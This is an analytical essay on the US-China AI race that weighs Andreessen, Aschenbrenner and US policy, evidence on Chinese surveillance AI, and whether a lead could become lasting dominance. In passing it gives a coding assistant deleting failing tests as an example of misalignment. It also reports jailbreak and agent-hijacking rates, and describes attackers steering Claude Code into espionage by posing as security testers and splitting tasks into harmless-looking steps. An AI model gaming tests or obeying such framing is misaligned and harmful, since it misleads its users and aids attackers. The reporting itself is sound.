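# The US-China AI race as a national security risk, and the use of Cold War strategy to manage it

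## The claim that losing to China is the greatest AI risk

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military power. Many American politicians, officials and investors describe this rivalry as a race. Some believe that losing it to China would be the worst outcome AI could bring, and that the United States should compete as it did against the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Critics reply that racing raises the chance of war and of building AI that nobody can control.

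### Andreessen's essay of June 2023

In a June 2023 essay on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the investor Marc Andreessen bluntly claimed that losing to China is the greatest AI risk. Most of the essay defends AI against five common fears, four of which he rejects. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He also objects that people who fear this offer no testable hypothesis. He argues that worry about hate speech and misinformation leads to censorship. He expects AI to raise employment and wages, because higher productivity lowers prices and frees spending for new goods. He also expects it to spread wealth, because the owners of a technology earn most by selling it to everyone. The fear he accepts is that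 AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. In response, he proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence, for instance against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

He turns to China only after this, calling it probably the scariest risk of all. He writes that the Communist Party sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop", and intends to spread that model abroad through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans (Chinese lending for infrastructure in other countries) and consumer apps such as TikTok. He concludes that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the warning a month later.

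Marc Andreessen proposes following President Ronald Reagan's strategy, which he credits with winning the Cold War. He interprets it as a call to "lean into AI as hard as we possibly can", and his plan ends with the words "We win, they lose." According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, the plan would let large companies and start-ups build AI aggressively, prevent the large ones from forming a government-protected cartel, and let open-source AI spread without barriers. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, quoted the last step, in which companies, scientists and governments work together "to drive American and Western AI to absolute global dominance".

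Parts of the essay are in tension. Andreessen argues that nobody can ban AI because it is "like air", and that market forces put every new technology into everyone's hands. If so, it is hard to see how China, or anyone, could stay dominant in it. Free open-source release would also give the technology to Chinese developers. His confidence that owners control their AI does support his fear of China, since the Chinese Communist Party would control its own. But he gives no estimate of how likely China is to win, and little argument that a win would last.

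### Five premises

The claim and the remedy together need five premises:

1. China would use a lead in AI for authoritarian control at home and abroad.
2. A lead in AI becomes lasting dominance.
3. China is racing and could win.
4. The other risks of AI are smaller.
5. Developing AI as fast as possible is the best response.

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing similarly in *Against racing to AGI*. In their version, the case assumes that very powerful AI is feasible soon, that controlling it would let one state dominate the others, that national security depends on which state that is, and that some rival is racing or probably will. They include nothing like premise 4, because many people who favour racing accept that AI carries other grave risks.

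A more modest advocate can weaken or drop much of this argument. They can reduce premise 1 to the claim that any hostile state with overwhelming power is a threat, whatever its form of government. Premise 3 still holds if China is not racing today but could start, or could steal what it needs. Without premise 2, an advocate can still say that the United States would lose influence, money and perhaps a battle during a temporary Chinese lead. That is a reason to compete, but hardly enough to make Chinese success the greatest risk of AI. Ranking that risk first requires premise 4, but supporting the policy does not, since someone might think loss of control is the worse danger and still believe that an American lead is the best protection against both. An advocate can also replace the speed in premise 5 with other means of staying ahead, such as better security at American laboratories or export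 controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to a rival).

Premise 5 is also a separate step, which does not follow from the other four. What matters for policy is how much each risk changes when a country races. Suppose racing lowers the probability of Chinese dominance by ΔC and raises the probability of some other catastrophe by ΔL, and let H stand for the harm of each. Racing then reduces expected harm only if

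ΔC × H(China) > ΔL × H(other).

Even if Chinese dominance is the larger risk, racing to prevent it may not reduce the total expected harm. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe would be twice as bad as Chinese dominance, and that racing cuts the chance of dominance from 20% to 10% but raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10%. Weighted by severity, dominance is the larger risk before the race (20 against 10). Racing reverses these figures, so the total expected harm stays the same.

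Advocates usually argue for premise 5 from what the rival might do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. A country that races alone gets 4, two countries that both hold back get 3 each, two that both race get 2 each, and a country that holds back alone gets 0. Racing has the higher payoff against both a restrained rival (4 against 3) and a racing one (2 against 0), so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. They reject this model because it assumes that losing is worse than mutual racing, which would be false if a joint race were likely enough to end in catastrophe for both sides.

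Andreessen compares the risks of AI with each other. Politicians often make a different claim, that falling behind China in AI is the dominant risk to American national security. That claim also requires a comparison with risks that do not depend on AI, such as a war over Taiwan or a natural pandemic. Neither claim entails the other. Someone who thinks every risk of AI is small compared with nuclear war can agree that Chinese dominance is the largest AI risk and still deny that it is the country's main security problem. Someone who expects AI to do most of its damage through unemployment, which few would call a security matter, can believe that falling behind China is the main security risk but not the greatest risk of AI.

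### The terms of the debate

An AI race in the strict sense is competition in which each side's main aim is to reach more capable AI before the other. A government that waives safety tests so that its laboratories get there before China's is racing, while a company that undercuts the price of a Chinese chatbot is competing but not racing. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as the most competent humans across cognitive work. A single AGI system could do the jobs of both a leading chemist and a leading lawyer. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans. Such a system might solve in an afternoon a problem on which whole institutes have spent decades. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" more broadly, as a name for AI in general.

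Alignment means making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. A coding assistant is misaligned if, for example, its user asks it to repair a program and it deletes the failing tests instead. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which humans can no longer correct or stop misaligned AI systems.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. A state that could find and destroy every enemy missile before launch would have one. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, but it did not have a decisive strategic advantage because it could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bombs.

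Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. For example, a state may leave a small neighbour alone because the neighbour's allies have promised to fight. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each nuclear power can destroy the other even if the other strikes first. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this position in the 1980s, with thousands of warheads each. MAD depends on second-strike capability, which means having nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate, such as missile submarines that an enemy cannot find. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response. If one state builds missile defences to protect its cities, the other may add warheads because its own threat of retaliation has weakened.

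### How the claim changed after 2023

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, supplied much of the argument that Andreessen had left out. According to Lawfare, he released a book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024, arguing that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* presents his case on China, starting with military power. He thinks billions of automated scientists and engineers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates that the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could matter as much. It might let the leading country locate hidden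 submarines and disable a rival's nuclear forces, so he does not expect MAD to protect the loser.

Aschenbrenner was more guarded on premise 3. He judged that Chinese models in 2024 at best matched those of second-tier American laboratories, but he worried about what would happen once the Party took AGI seriously. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, so it might build larger computing clusters. Weak security at American laboratories would let it steal their algorithms or finished models. He feared that China would use them to create a permanent dictatorship, because robotic police and soldiers who obey one leader would remove the danger of coups and uprisings that past dictators faced.

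Aschenbrenner does not hold premise 4. He expects superhuman systems to be very difficult to control, and he fears new weapons that could kill on a vast scale. He values a lead partly because it would give the United States time to check that its systems were safe. A two-year lead would allow a six-month pause in the middle of the most dangerous period, but a two-month lead would not. He thinks a treaty between equals would fail because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly racing ahead. He would therefore offer China a deal only once an American victory was clear, promising non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for safety norms and limits on proliferation. His position is more careful than Andreessen's, but it depends heavily on the leader actually slowing down and the loser waiting for the offer. Aschenbrenner himself expects a strong temptation to disable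 the enemy's computing clusters before the gap becomes irreversible.

In November 2024 the claim became a formal recommendation to Congress. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress had created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, and all 12 members voted for the report. They wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which gives a defence project first call on industrial supplies. They defined AGI inconsistently, as systems that are as good as or better than humans in all cognitive domains and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. The commission also warned that Xi Jinping's concentration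 of personal authority has raised the risk of miscalculation and conflict, a danger that a lead in AGI would not obviously remove.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the program, explained it to Axios (2025). He defended premise 3 as a precaution, arguing that the United States should assume that China may at any time turn out to be further ahead than expected, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover it. When the interviewer asked about humans losing control of AGI, he granted that there were risks and said, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That is a good answer to the question of which government should have AGI, but the interviewer had asked whether any government could control it.

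By July 2025 the prize had changed to what President Donald Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". His statement opens the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which carries the title *Winning the Race*, and describes this dominance as a national security imperative. The plan's introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments by researchers at that think tank, argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. The official summary therefore emphasizes getting other countries to adopt American systems, hardware and standards. The White House also included work on biosecurity and on evaluating the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, so its officials recognized some other risks.

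This is a contest for market share and influence, and it doesn't fit the strict definition of a race well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race has a goal state at which somebody has won, and that nobody speaks of a race for GDP. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, from the consultancy American Global Strategies, takes this view further. It calls the competition "a marathon, not a sprint", argues that American AI should be cheap and abundant enough for the world to choose it, and suggests that export controls on general-purpose AI may have outlived their usefulness. Aschenbrenner, who had praised those controls as prescient, wanted to deny China the technology. People who agree that America must win can therefore disagree about whether to sell chips to China, because they mean different things by winning.

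In September 2026 Trump dismissed the other risks, as Andreessen had. On 13 September, a day after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had urged the industry to slow down, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted it to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also said winning would help to address the risks, and that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the industry's concerns "a hoax" in the following days. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, was more measured. He wanted "some guardrails" so that AI would not run away,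 and said that losing the American edge to China "would be a national security threat". Johnson's statement is much easier to defend than Andreessen's because he did not rank the threat against any other.

### Accepting the threat and rejecting the ranking

Some of the people who worry most about China deny premise 4. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told a U.S. House committee in June 2025 that the United States was in two races with China. The first is for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and he wanted America to dominate it through deregulation, fast military adoption and better protection of its technology. The second is for superintelligence, in which he said humanity was competing "against time and our own creation". He said this race "cannot be won – only survived", and proposed narrow talks with Beijing that might lead to a treaty if each side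 could verify the other's compliance. Amodei holds related views. He has argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do, and he now wants the industry to slow down.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the point more generally. They grant for the sake of argument that AGI is near, that it would confer a decisive strategic advantage, that it matters greatly who gets it and that rivals are racing. They still conclude that racing is in no country's interest, because it raises several catastrophic risks, including a takeover by misaligned AI and a preventive war by a state that fears being left behind. Their argument does not depend on a favorable view of the Chinese government.

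Much of the disagreement is about whether developers can control a superintelligence. The Party can use one to police its citizens or coerce other countries only if the system does what the Party wants. If developers do not know how to align such a system, an American one threatens Americans about as much as a Chinese one would, and it matters much less which country wins. Andreessen assumes that AI always remains under its owners' control. Those who do not assume this can answer, as Aschenbrenner does, that a country with a comfortable lead has time to solve the problem. They can also answer that researchers learn to align powerful systems mainly by working on them, so slowing down improves safety less than it seems to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this among the common arguments for racing. The argument about a comfortable lead works only if the leading country is willing to use up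 its lead, and Andreessen advises going "as fast and hard as we possibly can".

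## What China would do with a lead in AI

Premise 1 is a prediction about how the Chinese government would use a lead it does not yet have, so the only possible evidence for or against it is how Chinese officials, soldiers and companies use AI now.

### Control at home

Chinese police buy more facial recognition technology after protests, and the technology seems to reduce later protests. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used a database of world news reports to identify 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They matched these by place and date with government purchasing records, which included about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the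 next quarter. Purchases had barely increased before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it. A third factor, such as local economic change, might still have driven both, so the economists repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

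It is harder to tell whether the technology suppresses protests, because police buy most of it where protests are most likely. Beraja and colleagues compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually brings protesters out. An extra standard deviation of previously purchased police AI reduced the effect of such weather by a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments. The result is still less certain than the finding on purchases, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is significant only at the 10% level.

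The contracts also helped the companies. A company that won its first police contract after local unrest went on to release about ten more software products over the next two years, a 49% increase. Some were for commercial customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression can therefore help fund technical progress, which makes repression easier.

These records end in 2020 and cover a single technology that is much simpler than today's frontier models. They are still good evidence for the domestic half of premise 1. But China did this without leading the world in AI, so a lead would extend an existing practice.

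### Influence abroad

Andreessen also expects China to spread its system to other countries. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of these sales and American companies 215, but their buyers differed more than their sales totals. After allowing for how China sells other advanced technologies, such as robotics, it was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The American figure was indistinguishable from zero. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest. They showed no such pattern when buying from the United States, nor did mature democracies when buying from China.

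Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections. Only one of the 21 heaviest buyers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the imports caused this. A government may buy cameras and harass the opposition as parts of the same effort to increase its control. The researchers also found a decline of similar size, though less certain, where such governments bought from American companies.

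China's intentions are also unclear from the sales. The Chinese government may subsidize exports to autocracies as foreign policy, or Chinese companies may simply make what these customers want. The economists could not test which explanation is right. About half of China's deals were with mature democracies. The trade supports the claim that Chinese AI helps autocrats abroad, but it is weak evidence that China plans to impose a political system on countries that do not want it.

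Language models might spread Chinese influence more directly, because people ask them about history and politics. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) notes that Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and he fears that cheap Chinese models will carry those values abroad. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested for this. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The rates were fairly low, however. One DeepSeek model followed misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones,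 according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

CAISI found a larger gap between languages in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model's agreement with party talking points was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's earlier ones. The pattern looks like censorship meant mainly for Chinese readers. But *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, and found almost the same refusals and official answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The results may differ because a company can add filters to a chatbot it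 runs itself, while someone who downloads a model can run it without them.

CAISI's most alarming results are about security. When its testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents that used the DeepSeek model to carry out tasks were also 12 times as likely as those using American models to obey an attacker's instructions. These weaknesses put users at risk from any criminal, but they look more like poor engineering than a Chinese government plan. CAISI also has a stake in the outcome, since it is part of the Commerce Department, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Data collection would give Beijing a more direct advantage. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee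 on the CCP, alleges that the DeepSeek app sends users' data to China, where a 2017 law requires companies to help the intelligence services.

China does not need to be ahead in AI to gain this influence. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, although CAISI judged them worse than the best American models. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026, NIST put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Foreign users may still choose a Chinese model because it is free to download and good enough for their needs, even if American models are better.

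### Coercion

The Chinese government has already openly declared one target for coercion: Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that it claims as its own territory. A 2005 Chinese law authorizes "non-peaceful means" to prevent the island's formal independence. In a 2019 defence white paper, the government predicted that AI would change how countries fight, and its armed forces have since worked on autonomous drones, software for finding targets and systems that advise commanders. If a modest lead in such systems let China find and hit approaching American ships faster than the United States could defend them, China might win a war over Taiwan without dominating anyone else.

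It is much less clear how well these systems would work. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. *AI and National Security*, Waxman's essay for the Ronald Reagan Institute, argues that military success will depend on organization and new ideas about fighting as well as on technology, and that it is unclear which side will adapt better. China's work on military AI is poor evidence of hostile aims, because the United States is developing the same kinds of systems. The better evidence is China's claim to Taiwan, which is decades older than modern AI. A lead in AI would make it easier for China to act on that claim.

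The best-documented hostile use so far is espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing, and divided the work into steps that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could check.

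The attackers used an American model, so they needed access to advanced AI but did not need China to lead in it. But they relied on an American company, Anthropic, which noticed the campaign and banned their accounts. Anthropic could not have done this if the group had been running an equally capable Chinese model on its own computers.

### One aim among several

There is good evidence that China sees AI as a tool of population control, but Andreessen was wrong to write that it sees AI only that way ("full stop"). In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a policy called AI Plus, which promotes AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Surveillance could come under governance, and perhaps under public welfare, but most of the plan is ordinary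 economic policy.

The surveillance industry also sells to customers outside government. Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 facial recognition companies, of which only 14% had won a public security contract. The average company released 2.4 commercial products per quarter and 1.7 for government, although the software that sorted products by customer was only 72% accurate. They deny that Chinese AI innovation comes mainly from repression, or that the country's political stability depends mainly on AI.

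Open-weight models fit Andreessen's description even less well. In his a16z essay, he calls Chinese consumer apps front ends to "centralized command and control AI", which could describe an app that runs on the company's own servers. But DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. A foreign company can retrain a copy to answer questions about Tiananmen Square and run it on its own machines, where Beijing cannot switch it off or read what users type.

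None of this refutes premise 1. A government that wants both growth and control can use a lead for both, and the police contracts show how one can support the other. But China's economic aims do change how other countries should respond. If China wanted only to control its population, foreign governments would have little to offer it. Because it also wants exports, investment and growth, it has something to lose from confrontation, and others can bargain with it. A Chinese lead would also be more threatening in some uses of AI than in others. For example, having the best robots in Chinese factories would hurt American manufacturers but would not take away anyone's right to vote.

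### Whether an American lead would be safer

A common objection is that unchecked AI power would be dangerous in anyone's hands. Aschenbrenner's fear of robotic police and soldiers who obey one leader applies to an American ruler as well as a Chinese one. AI could also replace the officials who might otherwise resign or leak documents. A company with the same power would not have to face voters. Andreessen, who expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", similarly warns against letting a small group of Americans decide what it may say. Drexel, who wants the United States to compete harder, concedes that American companies were indispensable in building China's surveillance system and that American AI may be weakening democracy more than it strengthens it.

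Those who favour an American lead reply that courts, elections and a free press make it different from a Chinese one. Waxman draws on the political scientist Aaron Friedberg, who argued that Americans' distrust of state power kept the Cold War from producing a much more intrusive government. Waxman thinks similar pressure exists today, and that the United States can "probably" compete in AI without eroding these strengths. In a more recent example, newspapers revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled the program unlawful, and Congress ended it. Chinese newspapers and courts could not have challenged the Ministry of State Security in this way.

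The trade in surveillance AI also supports this reply. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems during unrest showed no consistent decline in the quality of their elections. This suggests that the buyer's institutions matter more than where the systems come from.

But these institutions protect a country's own citizens better than they protect foreigners. American companies also sold surveillance AI to autocracies, and only three of the 23 in the export study had announced limits on such sales. When Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, it left the NSA free to collect foreigners' communications. Courts and legislatures are also slow. The phone records program ran for more than a decade before Congress ended it, and a government with a fast-growing lead in AI might do lasting damage in much less time. The reply therefore gives Americans and their allies good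 reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, as long as courts and voters can still restrain whoever controls the AI, but it gives people elsewhere a weaker reason.

### From present conduct to a decisive lead

If China led in AI, it would almost certainly use its better systems to control its own population, because it already uses AI this way and a lead would give it no reason to stop. An attempt to take Taiwan is less certain. China's government says openly that it wants control of the island, but nobody outside the leadership knows how much the fear of an American response holds it back, or what it would do without that fear.

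The prediction that China would force its system on the rest of the world has the least support. Its companies have sold surveillance technology to governments that wanted it, and its models have spread because people chose to download them. Advocates of racing can answer that China persuades and sells only because it is too weak to compel, and that a decisive lead would change this. That is possible, and the stakes are high enough to take it seriously. But this argument relies much less on China's record than on the danger of any state that nobody can resist. It also applies to some degree to the United States, and it matters only if a lead in AI could make a country that powerful.

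## Whether a lead in AI becomes lasting dominance

A lead in AI would give a country lasting dominance only if four things happened: better models sped up AI research, faster research widened the lead, the wider lead brought economic and military strength, and that strength left rivals unable to fight back. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, there would be a 24% chance of all four happening. Even that is a high chance for an outcome as bad as permanent rule by a hostile state.

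### The research feedback loop

AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments. A better model helps its developers find better training methods, which they can use to build an even better model. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that this doesn't follow, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when nobody adds researchers or chips.

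To see when a lead grows, suppose a country needs 12 months to build its next generation of AI, and its rival starts the same work six months later. Each generation improves capability by the same amount, both countries have the same resources, and neither can copy the other. The table shows the gap between them, in generations, at three moments.

| Time needed for each new generation | Gap when the leader finishes its 1st | Its 4th | Its 8th |
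|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth each time | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Stays at 12 months | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rises by a quarter each time | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The rival stays exactly six months behind in every row. In the top row, each six months brings more progress than the last, so the gap in progress widens even though the rival never slows down. This could not continue forever, since it would fit an infinite number of generations into 60 months, but it might last long enough for the gap to matter.

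Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the real loop is. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and trace how a one-point gain leads to further gains by raising research productivity. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so the economists assume that 1% more effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. A one-point gain therefore leads to another full point only if it raises research productivity by about 15%.

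By a rough estimate, each additional point in a model's score now makes engineers about 9% more productive. When Anthropic launched its coding tool in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026 its models scored 16 points higher, and its engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, one extra point leads to about 0.6 more, then about 0.3, and the effect dies out.

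This estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely exaggerated, and engineers' work is only one input to research, alongside computing power. But the 9% is an average, and the effect of each point has probably been rising. If the first ten points had raised productivity by only half, and the last six had brought it to four times its starting level, the recent rate would already be above 15%. The threshold is also uncertain. It falls to about 7% if the economists' formula uses another estimate they cite, in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. The evidence therefore neither shows nor rules out that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

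There are other signs that the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a test of research decisions at Anthropic, an April 2026 model did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures come from companies describing their own products, and neither measures how much faster overall research is moving.

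The best objection is that AI researchers would soon run short of other resources, such as computing power. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, so having more good ideas might just mean longer waits for chips to test them. AI might also speed up only part of the work. If two stages of training each use half the computing power, and AI eliminates the computing needed for one, overall efficiency only doubles. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) raises another problem, the delay before an improvement in AI makes research more productive. Even a strong feedback loop builds slowly if each round has to wait months for a training run.

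A chip shortage would slow both countries, but it would hurt the one with fewer chips more. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. If so, a country with fewer chips could know all of its rival's methods and still not benefit fully from them. This supports the case for an American lead, and for export controls, more than the case that China would pull away.

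An acceleration might also be narrow. The economists think it is more likely in tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics, than across all economically useful work. A country could then pull far ahead in writing training code but gain much less in running hospitals or planning a military campaign.

### How large the lead must be, and how rivals shrink it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single level of AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over everyone below it, though advocates of racing often imagine such a level. If AI improves through many small steps, a country at step 30 might overwhelm one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Coming first would then matter little unless the runner-up were far behind.

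Drexel describes the opposite view, in which the first country to make a decisive breakthrough reaches "civilizational escape velocity". He compares AI with iron, which helped the Assyrians expand at their neighbours' expense. But the Babylonians and Medes who destroyed the Assyrian empire had iron too. For a lead in AI to last, the leader's advantage would have to grow faster than others could copy it. A strong research loop could do this, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power. The objection about the size of the lead is therefore convincing if the loop is weak, but much less so if it is strong.

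One of the two main ways rivals can copy a leader is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anyone who can buy access to the leading model can collect its answers, usually for far less than the model cost to develop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. A leader could prevent distillation by keeping its best models to itself, but it would then lose the revenue and wide use that make them valuable. It could still use them privately for AI research, so secrecy would make the most sense when the research loop was strongest.

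The other way is to steal the model's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest protects against the most determined operations by well-resourced states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and the philosophers doubt that any quick fix could raise them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. A rival that can steal each new model, and has the skill to run and improve it, never falls far behind.

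Theft has limits, however. In the top row of the table, a rival that stole every model three months after it was finished would still end up about 1.2 generations behind, compared with 2.1 without theft. The rival would also need enough chips to run the stolen models and train their successors. And theft might stop working if the leader used its AI to improve its security.

All of this weakens the case for speed more than the case for trying to stay ahead. If Chinese spies can take American models within months, building those models faster mostly gives both countries better AI sooner. An American company might preserve more of its lead by spending six months securing its weights than by spending that time training a larger model.

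### Adoption and economic power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading a new technology through their whole economy, and that inventing it first matters much less. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, among the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the United States having many more ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use across many industries.

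If AI follows this pattern, the country with the best models may not be the one that gains most from them. Perry World House's conference report *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) describes the United States as leading in frontier models, computing infrastructure and investment but lagging in adoption and public trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) contrasts American companies' emphasis on breakthroughs with the Chinese government's emphasis on using AI across existing industries. But Ding found in 2023 that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so his argument does not automatically favour China.

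Advocates of premise 2 can reply that AGI would spread differently from electricity, which took decades to transform factories, partly because managers had to redesign buildings and workers had to learn new skills. An AI system that could do any cognitive job would already have the skills and could help with the redesign. This is a good reply for office work, but it is weaker where adoption depends on building power stations, changing licensing rules or gaining customers' trust.

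Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, models when an economic lead lasts. The model has a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Each gap tends to close as the follower catches up, but the gaps also reinforce each other. Wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI (a feedback of strength β), and better AI encourages wider use (strength ρ). When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if

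β × ρ > (rate at which the quality gap closes) × (rate at which the usage gap closes).

Suppose both gaps would otherwise close at 20% a year, so the right-hand side is 0.04. If each feedback has a strength of 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead fades. If each has a strength of 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the lead grows. A country could therefore pull away by using AI more, without any explosion in AI research.

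Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with different assumptions. When the leader had a six-month head start and investment flowed quickly to wherever it was most productive, the two economies converged in 20% of runs. In 53%, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. In the rest, the lead grew slowly, and the leader typically ended up only about 30% richer.

Sytsma says these percentages are not forecasts, and they reflect the model's inputs more than the world. He drew the parameter for AI research feedback evenly from a range between -0.30 and 0.50, where any positive value means that a lead in quality reinforces itself. About five-eighths of the runs therefore began by assuming something close to an intelligence explosion. Comparing those runs with the rest is more informative. Across all the simulations, the leader became 100 times richer in nearly 80% of the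 runs with self-reinforcing research and in only about 5% of the others.

Sytsma's model also gives advocates an argument for acting early. In it, the follower can respond once the leader is five times richer, for example by restricting the leader's chips and hardware. When research was self-reinforcing, even a strong response prevented the 100-fold gap in only 12% of cases. But Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and, like Andreessen, that it stays under its owners' control.

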